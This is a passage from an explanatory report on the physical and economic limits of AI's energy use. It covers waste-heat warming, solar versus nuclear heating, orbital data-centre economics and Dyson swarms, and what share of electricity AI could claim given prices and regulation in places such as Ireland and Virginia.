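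Two other choices in GATE have larger effects. First, Epoch AI multiplies the full 5e22 joules by the efficiency of the chips, which ignores the heat from power plants. With nuclear power, only about a third of that energy would reach the computers. Second, the model sets the cap in operations, at 2e38 FLOP a year, assuming chips are as efficient as CMOS allows. With hardware at 1e12 FLOP/J, that much computing would release 36 times as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun, and because the cap is gradual, the model would still permit half of it. The heat limit therefore works as intended only once chips are close to the CMOS efficiency limit.

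### Why the source of the power matters

Fission, fusion and fossil fuels add new heat, whereas solar panels mostly divert sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway. Some of that light becomes electricity, which turns into heat in a data centre instead of in the soil. The planet's total changes only if the panel is darker or lighter than what it covers:

> added heat = sunlight on the panels × (share the ground reflected − share the panels reflect)

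Bright desert sand reflects about 35% of sunlight, farmland 20%, open sea 6% and ordinary panels perhaps 10%. The table applies these values to an output of 2.2e14 watts, which solar farms on a tenth of all land could supply. As in the earlier land estimate, the panels are 20% efficient and lose a further quarter of their output.

| Source of 2.2e14 W of electricity | Heat added per watt delivered | Heat over the whole planet (W/m²) | Eventual warming (°C) |
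|---|---|---|---|
| Fission or fusion, one-third efficient | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Panels on bright desert | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Panels on farmland | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Panels on the sea | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Solar power has a clear advantage, though it is less than twofold in the sunniest places. More efficient cells would increase this advantage because they need less dark surface for the same output. These figures are rough because large solar farms also change evaporation, wind and cloud. Solar power sent down from orbit lacks the advantage because it adds energy that would otherwise have missed Earth.

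In Balbi and Lingam's version of this calculation, solar power from perfectly black panels causes 30% as much heating as nuclear power. The 30% is the share of sunlight that the whole planet reflects. Most of that reflection happens in clouds and air, where panels on the ground can't prevent it, so using the full share overstates solar power's heating. They also assume that panels convert all the light they absorb into electricity, which understates the heating. Because of these two simplifications, 30% is a poor guide to any particular site.

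The distinction explains most of the gap between GATE's cap and Carl Shulman's much larger energy budgets. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman suggests that people could harvest 5% or 10% of the sunlight reaching Earth, which he takes to be close to the most energy use the planet could sustain. That is roughly 1e16 to 2e16 watts, or over a million watts per person, and 6 to 12 times GATE's cap. Nuclear plants supplying 1e16 watts of electricity would release 3e16 watts of heat and warm the planet by about 16 °C before any feedbacks, but solar panels on the sea or on ordinary land might add very little heat.

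Shulman names heat, rather than fuel, as the constraint on fission, and remarks that with enough reactors the oceans would eventually boil. For nuclear power, heat does seem to be the hardest limit on Earth to engineer around, as the introduction to the interview puts it. Engineers can find more uranium or build better reactors, but they can't enlarge the planet's surface or change the physical law that governs how it radiates heat.

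### How long energy use could keep growing

Physicists studied this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1969 the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko wrote that, at the growth rate of the time, human heat production would rival the energy coming from the Sun in less than two hundred years. His forecast requires growth of about 5% a year. Energy use has since grown by about 2% a year, which would delay that point by centuries.

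In the journal *Eos* in July 2008, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson calculated that 5,000 terawatts (5e15 watts) of waste heat would warm the planet by 3 °C. Humanity would reach that level around 2300 if its energy use grew by 2% a year from 16 terawatts, according to WhatTheyThink. His result matches the rule of 0.3 °C for each watt per square metre, which leaves out climate feedbacks. With feedbacks, 1,900 terawatts would cause the same warming, and humanity would reach that level in about 2250.

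Chaisson's dates are based on the idea that a growing economy needs ever more energy. *Limits to clean energy* (2008), a blog post that discusses his paper, calculates that even if everyone in the world used as much energy as Americans do, the heat would come to only about a third of a watt per square metre. That is a good reason to doubt the extrapolation for a stable human population, but a weaker one for AI, because the number of AI systems doesn't depend on the number of people.

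Some researchers expected effects sooner. *Heat we emit could warm the Earth* (2008) reports that Nick Cowern and Chihak Ahn of Newcastle University argued that waste heat could contribute significantly to warming within a century, even if the world phased out coal. Balbi and Lingam cite climate models in which waste heat adds up to 1 °C over the next century. By the rule with feedbacks, 1 °C of warming in that time would require energy use to grow by 3.5% a year, well above the recent average, to 32 times today's level. Regional effects come earlier. UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux* presents Flanner's data, which show waste heat of 0.39 watts per square metre over the continental United States and 0.68 over western Europe, 10 to 17 times the global average.

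Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, made the best-known growth calculation in his 2011 essay "Galactic-Scale Energy". American energy use has grown by 2.9% a year since 1650. Murphy used a slightly lower rate, 2.3%, which multiplies energy use by ten every century. Energy Central's *The energy virus* summarises his finding that such growth would require all the sunlight striking Earth within 400 years. Soon after that, waste heat alone would bring the surface to the boiling point of water. Murphy meant to show that growth at this rate has to stop, not to predict the temperature in 2400.

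Balbi and Lingam reach a similar conclusion with slower growth. They find that if energy use grows 1% a year, a planet becomes uninhabitable within about a thousand years of the start of its industrial growth, which they place around 1800 for Earth. One of their thresholds is a rapid warming of 6 °C, which might cause ecosystems to collapse worldwide. The other is a temperature of 42 °C, at which a planet could begin to lose its oceans. By their formula, reaching the first threshold takes about 1e16 watts, and energy use growing 2% a year would reach that level in roughly 315 years.

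Their paper also gives a maximum power for a habitable planet like Earth, but this figure is best avoided because it doesn't match the paper's own equation. The published range of 0.85 to 0.9 on Kardashev's scale corresponds to 3e14 to 1e15 watts, which would warm Earth by only 0.2 to 0.6 °C according to the paper's formula. For a star like the Sun, the equation for the maximum gives about 5e17 watts, and that is for a planet that starts out much colder than Earth. The equation yields the published range if starlight is entered as a multiple of what Earth receives instead of in watts per square metre.

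All these dates depend far more on the growth rate than on the details of the climate. If energy use grew by 2% a year, it would reach GATE's cap in about 220 years, compared with 17 years at 30% growth.

### What could loosen the limit

More efficient chips would allow more computing within the same heat limit. The futurist Anders Sandberg points out on the podcast Clearer Thinking that today's computers are very far from the Landauer limit. A tenfold gain in FLOP/J would allow as much computing as a tenfold higher heat limit, without further warming the climate.

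People could also offset waste heat by reducing other sources of warming. Removing all the greenhouse gases they have added to the air would offset 1.4e15 watts, almost as much as GATE's entire cap. Reflecting an additional 1% of incoming sunlight would offset 1.7e15 watts. Particles in the upper atmosphere could do that, but they could alter rainfall, and people would have to replace them continually. If people stopped replacing them while the computers kept running, the warming would return quickly.

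How much warming to accept is a political decision. Shulman compares the problem to climate change, since heat released in any country warms all of them, and imagines governments dividing quotas for heat emissions by population or past economic output. Under such quotas, a country that ran its computers on solar power could do more computing than one that relied on reactors.

Shulman also suggests moving energy-hungry computing off the planet. Results can travel back to Earth as signals that carry almost no energy, so data centres don't need to be near their customers as much as most industries do. Computers in space would still have to radiate their heat away, but that heat would no longer warm Earth.

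## Power budgets beyond Earth

A satellite in a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit passes over the poles and stays above the line between day and night, so its solar panels are almost always in sunlight. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) of Google report in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* that a panel there can receive up to eight times as much energy in a year as one at a middle latitude on the ground. The advantage over a sunny desert is smaller. A desert receives about 250 watts per square metre averaged over day and night, and a panel in orbit receives 1,361, or 5.4 times as much. The orbital panel also needs far less battery storage because it has no night.

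Panels in orbit take no land from farms or forests, and computers there release their heat outside the atmosphere. Low orbit only partly removes the terrestrial heat limit, however. From 650 km up, Earth fills nearly 30% of the sky, so a satellite that radiated equally in all directions would send that share of its heat towards the planet. Satellites in higher orbits would send much less.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect the dawn-dusk band of low Earth orbit to hold terawatts of computing, which is comparable to the 3.7 terawatts of electricity the world now generates. Solar farms on a tenth of Earth's land could supply 220 terawatts. On those figures, low orbit is attractive because it requires no land or grid connections, but a power budget far larger than Earth's would need higher orbits or orbits around the Sun.

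### Hardware in orbit

Very little of this exists yet. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite with a single Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025. Google launched the first prototype of Project Suncatcher, its orbital computing project, on 1 October 2026 (Beals, 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). The satellite carries four of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. Xinhua's *Google launches satellite carrying AI chips to test performance in space* (2026) reports that the satellite made contact and was working as expected. By the end of the month one of the chips had answered a query, which Beals (2026), in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, describes as the first AI response from a data-centre-class TPU in orbit.

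The AI data center prototype that Google launched into orbit is about the size of a refrigerator, and its chips can run for only about 15 minutes before they have to cool down (Maxwell, 2026, *Google Launches AI Data Center Prototype Into Orbit on SpaceX Rocket*). Four such chips draw on the order of a kilowatt. An orbital system as large as the largest AI sites on the ground would need roughly a million times as much power.

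### Licences, filings and targets

On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites under the name Starmind. According to David's *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation* (2026), this was the first time the US had authorised a constellation of data centres in space. The first design, AI1, is 20 metres tall and 70 metres across with its panels open (TechSpot, *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite*, 2026).

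The licence is weak evidence that the constellation will exist. *Starmind* (Canales, 2026) explains that the licence requires only one satellite by November 2033, and that the FCC declined to judge whether orbital data centres make commercial sense. The FCC also accepted SpaceX's plan for limiting debris only for altitudes below 600 km, but SpaceX plans to put nearly all the satellites higher. SpaceX may move before its deadline, since *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (Griessel, 2026) gives 2027 as a possible date for computing in orbit.

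In its stock-market filing, SpaceX says it aims to add 100 GW of orbital computing a year, more than three times the power that all AI uses today. Terafab, a chip-making venture that Sharma lists among the largest infrastructure commitments ever announced, aims to produce a terawatt of AI compute a year. If each year's chips ran for five years, the total in use would eventually reach 5 terawatts, more than the world's present electricity generation.

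Starcloud has asked the FCC to approve 88,000 satellites with a combined 20 GW of computing, or about 230 kilowatts each. It plans to launch its next design, Starcloud-3, on SpaceX's Starship rocket, and recently added $250 million to an earlier funding round of $170 million (Rising (2026), in *Data Centers in Space*). Google plans a pair of satellites for 2027. Its longer-term design has 81 satellites flying 100 to 200 metres apart, close enough for lasers to carry data between them at the speeds AI chips need.

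### One gigawatt in orbit

Suppose a fleet of satellites in dawn-dusk orbits generates 1 GW and uses all of it for computing. Most of the inputs come from Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, who start from the Starlink v2 mini, a SpaceX communications satellite that weighs 575 kg and generates an estimated 28 kW.

| Quantity | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Solar array | 1,361 W/m², 22% efficient cells covering 90% of the array | 3.7 km² |
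| Radiator | 60 °C, both faces radiating, edge-on to the Sun | 0.87 km² |
| Mass | 20.5 kg per kilowatt, as in Starlink, plus 5 kg per square metre of radiator | 25,000 tonnes |
| Launches | Starship carrying 200 tonnes | 125 |
| Launch cost at $200 per kg | Five-year satellite life | $1,000 per kilowatt per year |
| Launch price that matches the ground | American data centres' electricity bills | $115–600 per kg |

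The array delivers 270 watts per square metre. A desert solar farm would need 67 square kilometres for the same gigawatt.

The radiator calculation uses the same law that sets Earth's temperature. A perfect radiator at 60 °C (333 K) emits 697 watts per square metre. Real surfaces reach about 90% of that, and a flat panel has two faces, so each square metre of panel emits 1,255 watts. It also absorbs about 100 watts of infrared from Earth, leaving a net 1,150. Because emission rises with the fourth power of temperature, a hotter radiator can be much smaller. To shed one gigawatt, a radiator would need 0.53 square kilometres of panel at 100 °C and about 1.5 at 20 °C. The chips limit how hot the radiator can run, because they have to be hotter than it is for heat to flow out of them.

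Mass is the least certain input, because a computing satellite would carry chips in place of Starlink's antennas and the radiator mass of 5 kg per square metre is an assumption. If satellites were twice as heavy, or if Starship carried half its planned 200 tonnes, the fleet would need 250 launches.

The calculation spreads the cost of launching 25 kg per kilowatt over five years and compares it with electricity bills on the ground. American data centres pay between $570 and $3,000 a year in electricity for each kilowatt of computing. At SpaceX's current price of about $3,600 per kg, launch alone would cost $18,000 per kilowatt per year. At $200 per kg it would cost $1,000, which is within the range that data centres pay on the ground. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues get $810 because they do not include the mass of the radiators.

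This comparison of launch and electricity costs leaves out the cost of building the satellites. Each dollar per kilogram of building cost has the same effect as a dollar per kilogram on the launch price. A spacecraft that cost $1,000 per kg to build, excluding its chips, would add $5,000 per kilowatt per year, though a site on the ground also needs a building and a cooling plant. So at $200 per kg, the launch price would no longer be prohibitive, but orbit would not necessarily be the cheaper place to compute.

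### Objections and replies

In four independent cost models that Canales reviewed, computing in orbit costs roughly 1.5 to over 3 times as much as on the ground. Google's head of data-centre energy puts the figure at up to 100 times, according to The Information's *Google Energy Chief*. SpaceX has warned investors that its orbital plans are unproven and may never be commercially viable, according to a Reuters report cited by Satellite Today (2026).

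Supporters reply that launch will become far cheaper. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that Starship would cost SpaceX about $460 per kg if it threw away every rocket, $60 if it flew each part ten times, and $15 if it flew each part a hundred times. These are internal costs, which SpaceX would pay to launch its own satellites, rather than the prices it charges customers. At $60 per kg, launching the example fleet would cost $300 per kilowatt per year, which is less than the cost of electricity anywhere in the American range. Cheaper launch is the best argument for orbital computing, but it depends on Starship, which had reached orbit only twice by the end of November 2026.

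Google's second projection is weaker. SpaceX's prices have fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total mass it has launched. If that trend continued from the introduction of the Falcon Heavy rocket, at $1,800 per kg and 400 tonnes launched, the price would reach $200 after another 370,000 tonnes, or about 1,800 Starship flights. But Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use $3,600 as the current price elsewhere in the paper. From that price, reaching $200 would take 13 doublings instead of 10, and the doublings would start from a larger total. Somebody would also have to pay for the early, more expensive flights. Launching 370,000 tonnes would be enough to put about 15 GW of computing satellites in orbit.

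The number of launches may be a harder limit than their price. Canales counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared across three sites, enough to put a little over 1 GW of the example fleet in orbit each year. SpaceX's goal of 100 GW a year would take 12,500 launches, and the company says in its own filing that the goal "will require thousands of launches per year". A terawatt a year would take 125,000, or about one every four minutes. Canales expects a pilot fleet at most. He once worked for Viasat, which formally opposed the licence, but the example gives much the same answer using Google's inputs.

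Satellites are hard to cool, even though space is cold, because there is no air or water to carry their heat away. The radiator in the example is less than a quarter the size of the solar array, which suggests that area isn't the main obstacle. It is harder to move heat from a hand-sized chip to a panel many metres away without heavy pumps that could fail. Google's 15-minute limit shows that its prototype hasn't solved this, although the company used a ready-made Planet Labs satellite rather than one designed around cooling the chips.

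Radiation looks more manageable. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues fired protons at a TPU and found no permanent failure from accumulated radiation at up to 20 times the dose expected in five years, though the chip's memory began to show irregularities at almost three times the five-year dose. They estimate that radiation would corrupt about one answer in 3 million without being detected, which is acceptable for a chatbot. Training is more demanding because thousands of chips work on one calculation for months. At the measured rate, a run on 10,000 chips would suffer an undetected error about every six minutes. The results may be somewhat optimistic because, according to Maxwell, Google later found that the original set-up shielded the chips more than a satellite would, and repeated some of the tests.

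Technicians can replace broken chips by hand on the ground, but doing so in orbit would be expensive. Google's simplest solution is to launch spares, which adds mass. Satellites also wear out. If each lasts five years, keeping 1 GW running would take 25 launches a year.

### The Sun's full output

SpaceX's application described its satellites as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", as quoted in the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The phrase refers to Kardashev's classes of civilisation. In his 1964 paper, a Type I civilisation used about 4e12 watts, close to humanity's consumption at the time. Type II used the whole output of its star, about 4e26 watts, and Type III the output of a galaxy, about 4e37 watts. Sagan's continuous version of the scale is logarithmic:

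> K = (log₁₀ of power in watts − 6) ÷ 10

This moved Type I up to 1e16 watts. Humanity's 2e13 watts gives a K of 0.73. Because the scale is logarithmic, the remaining 0.27 is a factor of 500 in power. The Sun's output of 3.86e26 watts gives a K of 2.06.

The idea of collecting all of that output is older than Kardashev's scale. In a 1960 paper in *Science*, the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that an industrial civilisation growing by 1% a year would multiply its needs a trillionfold within about 3,000 years and would eventually surround its star with collectors. He calculated that the mass of Jupiter, spread over a sphere at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, would make a shell two or three metres thick. Taking Jupiter apart would use as much energy as the Sun emits in 800 years. Dyson wanted astronomers to look for the infrared light that such a civilisation would have to give off as waste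 heat.

Readers often pictured a solid shell, now known as a Dyson sphere. In reply to letters about the paper, Dyson wrote that such a shell was mechanically impossible and that he had meant a loose swarm of objects on separate orbits. Project Suncatcher's clusters resemble a very small part of such a swarm, but they orbit Earth instead of the Sun.

The Sun emits 2.2 billion times as much light as reaches Earth, because its light spreads over a sphere with a radius of 150 million km and Earth's disc blocks only a tiny part of it. This ratio is why Forethought adds nine orders of magnitude for solar power in space, on top of what panels on Earth could capture. Forethought's factor of a billion is a cautious rounding. Multiplying its terrestrial budget of 1.1e16 watts of electricity by a billion gives 1.1e25 watts, only 3% of what the Sun emits. A swarm that turned 20% of the Sun's light into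 electricity would supply about seven times Forethought's figure.

No plausible launch industry could launch such a swarm from Earth. At the example's 25 kg per kilowatt, it would weigh 1.9e24 kg, about a third of Earth's mass. Collectors weighing only 1 kg per square metre, placed at Earth's distance from the Sun, would still use up most of Mercury's mass. The builders would have to mine and manufacture in space, and would need machines that could copy themselves using material from asteroids or planets, which nobody has built.

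Under most assumptions about growth, the full swarm would also come after this century. Energy use would have to rise by a factor of 2e13, which would take about 1,500 years at 2% a year and about 117 years at 30%. If self-copying machines doubled the supply every year, it would take only 44 years, so growth rates alone don't rule out a full swarm this century. Sharma treats everything beyond Type I as a thought experiment. For estimates of AI computation before 2100, the Sun's output mainly shows that sunlight will not run out.

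## Estimating the share of energy that AI could claim

Assigning AI 100% of a power budget gives the strict upper bound, but leaves nothing for farms, homes or the factories that make the chips. Choosing a smaller share requires a judgement about what people would pay for and what governments would allow. The starting point for that judgement is AI's present share, about 1% of the world's electricity.

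### Shares that other authors assume

Sharma tabulates shares of 1%, 5% and 10%, and treats anything from 0.1% to 50% as plausible in the long run. He supports the low end with data showing that all data centres together used 0.24% of primary energy in 2024, and with IEA projections that imply 0.5–1% by 2030. He gives no argument for 50%. He also describes 1–10% as a conservative range, although its lower end is about four times the share that data centres used in 2024.

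In March 2025, Forethought estimated that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and suggested that this share could "perhaps" increase 100-fold, to 10–30%. AI's share has since grown so much that another 100-fold increase would require all the world's electricity, so the 10–30% figure is a better basis for new estimates than the multiplier.

Sharma's percentages are also shares of primary energy, while Forethought's are shares of electricity. Ten per cent of primary energy is 2e12 watts, about 60% of the electricity the world now consumes. Half of primary energy is more than all the electricity that the world's present energy supply could generate.

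Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, derive AI's share of electricity instead of assuming it. They added AI to the Global Change Analysis Model, which simulates energy and land markets, and ran it for the United States. In the model, AI competes with other sectors for electricity. AI data centres use 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, about 10% of American electricity.

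When Kim and colleagues varied how strongly demand for AI responds to price, AI's electricity use changed by no more than 5%. Their assumption about income had a much larger effect. In their main case, a 1% rise in income raises demand for AI by 2.5%. When they increased that response to 3.5%, AI's electricity use in mid-century was about 150% higher than in the main case, which would give AI a little over a fifth of total electricity use if other uses stayed the same.

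The 10% figure depends on two doubtful assumptions. The main case assumes that chips never become more efficient, which makes the estimate of electricity use too high. It also assumes that demand depends only on prices and incomes, not on how capable the AI is, which probably makes the estimate too low. The weak response to price is a more useful finding than the 10% figure because the costs of running AI explain it.

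### Electricity's part in the cost of AI

Epoch AI estimates that a typical American AI data centre with 1 GW of computing equipment costs $8.5 million per megawatt each year, including the cost of servers and buildings spread over their working lives. The model assumes electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), a PUE of 1.14 and average use of 71% of capacity. One megawatt of equipment then consumes 1,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 1.14 × 0.71, or 7.1 million kWh a year, which costs $590,000. Electricity is therefore about 7% of the total cost. This share would be 5% if the computing equipment lasted only three years, and 8% if it lasted seven.

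Everything other than electricity costs about $1.12 for each kWh the site consumes, 13 times the price of the electricity. Doubling the electricity price would raise the total cost by only 7%, and a tenfold increase would raise it by 63%.

Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, estimate that American AI could use up to 326 TWh in 2028, or 7.2% of the country's electricity. That electricity would cost about $23 billion. By Epoch AI's ratio, the same data centres would cost about $390 billion a year in total. Litowitz and colleagues argue that a century of regulation has kept industrial electricity prices below the true cost of supply, giving AI companies a hidden subsidy like the one that has long helped aluminium smelters and steel mills. If they are right, ending the subsidy would help other customers but hardly reduce AI's demand.

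### How much an AI operator could pay

The highest price an operator could pay without losing money follows from the value of the work:

> highest affordable price per kWh = (value of a year's work − yearly costs other than electricity) ÷ kWh used in a year

On today's hardware, a brain-equivalent AI worker would draw roughly 1 kilowatt from the grid continuously if it needs 1e15 FLOP/s, and roughly 20 kilowatts if it needs 1e16. The 1-kilowatt worker uses 8,760 kWh a year, and its costs other than electricity, at $1.12 per kWh, come to about $9,800. If its work is worth $100,000 a year, its operator could pay up to (100,000 − 9,800) ÷ 8,760, or $10.30 per kWh, for electricity, which is over 120 times the price Epoch AI assumes.

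The second worker uses 175,200 kWh a year and has other annual costs of about $195,000. If its work were worth $100,000 a year, it would lose money even with free electricity. It would have to produce about $210,000 a year to break even at the current electricity price. If it produced $300,000 a year, its operator could pay up to 60 cents per kWh.

The table compares these bids with those of other users. The figures for cars, smelters and heat pumps are illustrations based on typical American prices.

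| User | Highest affordable price per kWh | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| AI worker drawing 1 kW | $10.30 | Work worth $100,000 a year |
| AI worker drawing 20 kW | $0.60 | Work worth $300,000 a year |
| Electric car | $0.35 | 3 miles per kWh, against a petrol car that does 30 miles on a $3.50 gallon |
| Aluminium smelter | $0.21 | 14,000 kWh per tonne, metal at $3,000 a tonne, all other costs ignored |
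| Heat pump | $0.17 | 3 units of heat per unit of electricity, against gas heat at 5.5 cents |

Smelters would leave first, because the most they could pay for electricity, after covering ore, labour and equipment, is well below 21 cents per kWh. Households have no single limit. Those in Virginia paid an average of 15.41 cents in May 2025, according to Axios' *Virginia's electricity costs rise amid data center boom* (2025), but most would pay far more to keep a refrigerator running. *Certificates without Electrons* (2026) cites an Illinois study which found that a 1% rise in price reduces household use by 0.09% at first and by 0.35% in the long run. At those rates, doubling the price would cut consumption by 6% at first and eventually by 22%. Halving consumption would take a sevenfold price increase, to more than a dollar per kWh, even in the long run, although nobody has observed how households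 behave at such prices.

An operator who has already bought the hardware will accept a lower return than one deciding whether to buy it. The 20-kilowatt worker that earns $100,000 a year is a bad investment, but once it exists, running it makes sense at any electricity price below 57 cents per kilowatt-hour, because switching it off would not recover the money spent on chips. High prices can therefore discourage new data centres without closing existing ones.

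### Why the share stops rising

Operators give the most valuable jobs to the first AI workers, so each additional worker earns less. As AI takes more electricity, the other users who remain are those who value it most, so displacing them costs more. AI's share stops rising when another AI worker would earn too little for its operator to outbid the next user.

A simple model shows how much this depends on the inputs. Suppose the world's electricity supply is fixed, all other users respond to price as the Illinois households do in the long run, and AI starts at a 1% share with electricity at 8.34 cents. The table shows AI's final share if the value of an additional worker halves each time AI's electricity use doubles, or only each time it quadruples.

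| AI worker and its value at the start | Value halves with each doubling | Value halves with each fourfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kW, $100,000 a year | 9% | 48% |
| 20 kW, $300,000 a year | 1.4% | 2% |

In the 48% case, the price of electricity rises to 53 cents per kWh, over six times the starting price, and the last AI worker earns just over $14,000 a year. In the two cases with the 20-kilowatt worker, the price hardly changes, and hardware costs stop the growth. A lower power draw per worker therefore raises AI's share of electricity in this model, because it makes many more jobs worth automating.

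The model leaves out new power plants, which would let AI expand without displacing other users. If other uses stayed as they are, AI could reach a 10% share with a 10% increase in total supply. A 30% share would need 41% more supply, and a 50% share would need nearly double the current supply. With new plants, the price would settle near the cost of building them, far below 53 cents, and AI's share could rise further.

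### Precedents for a large share

Few industries have ever used more than a tenth of a large country's energy. Transport uses roughly a fifth of the world's primary energy, and steelmaking uses about 6%. Ostrovsky reports that air conditioning uses 12% of American electricity and lighting 8%, and calculates that AI data centres in the United States could need 100 GW by 2030 if present trends continue. All of American industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025.

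War is the usual example of a country redirecting its resources quickly. In 1943 American smelters made about 835,000 tonnes of aluminium, mostly for aircraft, using roughly 20,000 kWh a tonne, or about 6% of the country's electricity. At its peak, the war effort took around 40% of American economic output, with petrol rationing and controls on what factories could make. That is a precedent for AI taking a 30–50% share of energy, but the wartime diversion lasted only a few years and the public accepted it because of the war.

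Data centres already use a higher share of electricity in some places. Our World in Data estimates that they use 1.5% of the world's electricity and 5% of America's, with AI-focused sites using perhaps 2% of America's. In *Powering Intelligence*, a brief from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), Blanford and Wilson expect data centres to use 9–17% of American electricity by 2030. Virginia is the only state where they already use more than 20%, and Blanford and Wilson expect that share to reach 39–57% by 2030. In their middle scenario, seven other states would also exceed 20%.

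These forecasts depend on how many announced projects get built. EPRI's high scenario includes every project under construction or in advanced planning, plus 30% of those in early planning, according to the American Public Power Association. Lovins (2025) recalls that in 1999 the American coal industry wrongly claimed that information technology would need half the country's electricity by 2020. He fears that power companies will now overbuild at a cost of at least $100 billion.

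### Ireland and Virginia

Ireland is a peacetime example of how far data centres' share of electricity can rise. They used 5% of the country's metered electricity in 2015 and 23% in 2025, when households used 28%, according to the Central Statistics Office. Other customers' consumption rose by 8% over the decade, so data centres did not displace them, but data centres accounted for more than three-quarters of the growth in demand.

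The authorities intervened when the data centres' share reached 14%. In November 2021 the regulator, the CRU, told grid operators to connect a new data centre only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The law firm William Fry calls the effect a de facto moratorium, or temporary ban, although the CRU had said that a moratorium was not appropriate. Growth in the data centres' consumption slowed from 31% in 2022 to 10% in both 2024 and 2025. Their share kept rising, probably because sites with earlier contracts were still expanding.

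In December 2025 the CRU published rules that allow new data centres to connect under certain conditions, but set no maximum share of electricity for them. A new data centre must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match its maximum demand. It must also meet at least 80% of its yearly consumption with additional Irish renewable power, and has six years to do so. The CRU cites a forecast that data centres will take 31% of Irish electricity by 2034.

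Virginia's regulator has concentrated on who pays. At hearings in 2025, many people complained that Dominion Energy, the state's largest electricity company, wanted higher household rates mainly to subsidise data centres. In its *Final Order* (2025), the Virginia State Corporation Commission let a typical household's monthly bill rise by $11.24 in 2026, instead of the $14.73 Dominion had requested. It attributed the increase partly to inflation that also affects other businesses, and rejected part of Dominion's forecast spending on data centres.

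The order also created a separate class for customers that need 25 megawatts or more, according to E&E News' *Virginia to treat data centers differently on the grid*. American Action Forum's *Virginia’s New Data Center Electricity Rate Class* reports that from January 2027 these customers must pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and 60% of the generation, whether they use it or not. This protects other customers if a data centre uses less power than it reserved. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) gives an example of what can happen without such protection. Some customers in the Pacific Northwest still pay for nuclear reactors that never produced any power, partly because an old forecast overestimated demand.

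Rules like Virginia's would barely reduce AI's share, because electricity is a small part of a data centre's costs. Refusing connections, as Ireland did, has a much larger effect.

### The case that governments will hold the share down

Voters see electricity prices on every bill, and they can blame data centres for an increase whether or not data centres caused it. Researchers disagree about whether data centres raise prices. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) argues that they do because new supply isn't keeping up, and that investors hesitate to build plants because demand is uncertain and overbuilding would reduce everyone's profits. The consulting firm E3 (2026) found no historical link between growing demand and rising rates. CloudHQ, a data-centre company, commissioned E3's latest work, but E3 also cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study in which rates tended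 to fall in states where demand grew. Growth can lower rates by spreading a grid's fixed costs over more customers, but only if the grid has spare capacity.

Spare capacity is running out in some regions. Wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and Ostrovsky reports an independent monitor's estimate that data centres contributed up to a quarter of the increase. Critics instead blame the regional grid operator's forecasts, and point out that prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many data centres. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites an official estimate that a typical household in Virginia would pay an extra $14–37 a month by 2040. This includes the cost of all the new supply needed to meet growing demand, as well as higher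 energy prices.

The International Data Center Authority found that serious opposition tends to begin once data centres use more than 5% of a country's electricity, according to a personal blog, jillienne (2026). This is a rough guide at best, since Ireland passed 5% in 2016 and did not restrict connections until 2021. But the United States is now at about that level, and opponents there were already blocking or delaying large projects in 2025. Some places have imposed moratoria, which developers have challenged in court as unconstitutional, according to a headline listed by the newsletter Faster, Please!.

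Opposition could grow for reasons unrelated to bills. A speaker in *14 Ways of Looking at AI* says polls show that 70–90% of Americans are sceptical of AI. The speaker doubts that they will pay perhaps a trillion dollars to modernise the grid for a technology whose makers say it will take their jobs. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, candidates from both parties campaigned on utility bills blamed on data centres, and Democrats won both houses of Congress. The news site Transformer judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the result is weak evidence that voters want a national limit.

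Many people who want more AI also accept rules about who pays for its power. The America First Policy Institute's *Powering America’s Future with Affordable, Reliable Electricity* says that data centres should build or buy the power they need instead of shifting costs to households. The Washington Examiner's *Don’t risk the AI revolution over electricity populism* argues that the largest technology companies can afford to do this and are willing to. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) opposes restricting one kind of demand and calls for faster connections for housing, hospitals and data centres. If these views prevail, governments will make AI companies pay for their power and let AI's share of energy rise.

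### The case that rivalry will push the share up

A government that fears falling behind another country has a reason to override local objections. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity the tightest constraint on American computing capacity. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese government in AI, though Anthropic would benefit from policies that help American AI developers. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the belief that the first country to reach advanced AI will gain a lasting advantage has created a willingness to treat AI as a wartime mobilisation. Asia Society thinks this belief is mistaken because rivals can copy the technology, and notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Even if Asia Society is right, the belief could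 still lead governments to direct electricity to data centres.

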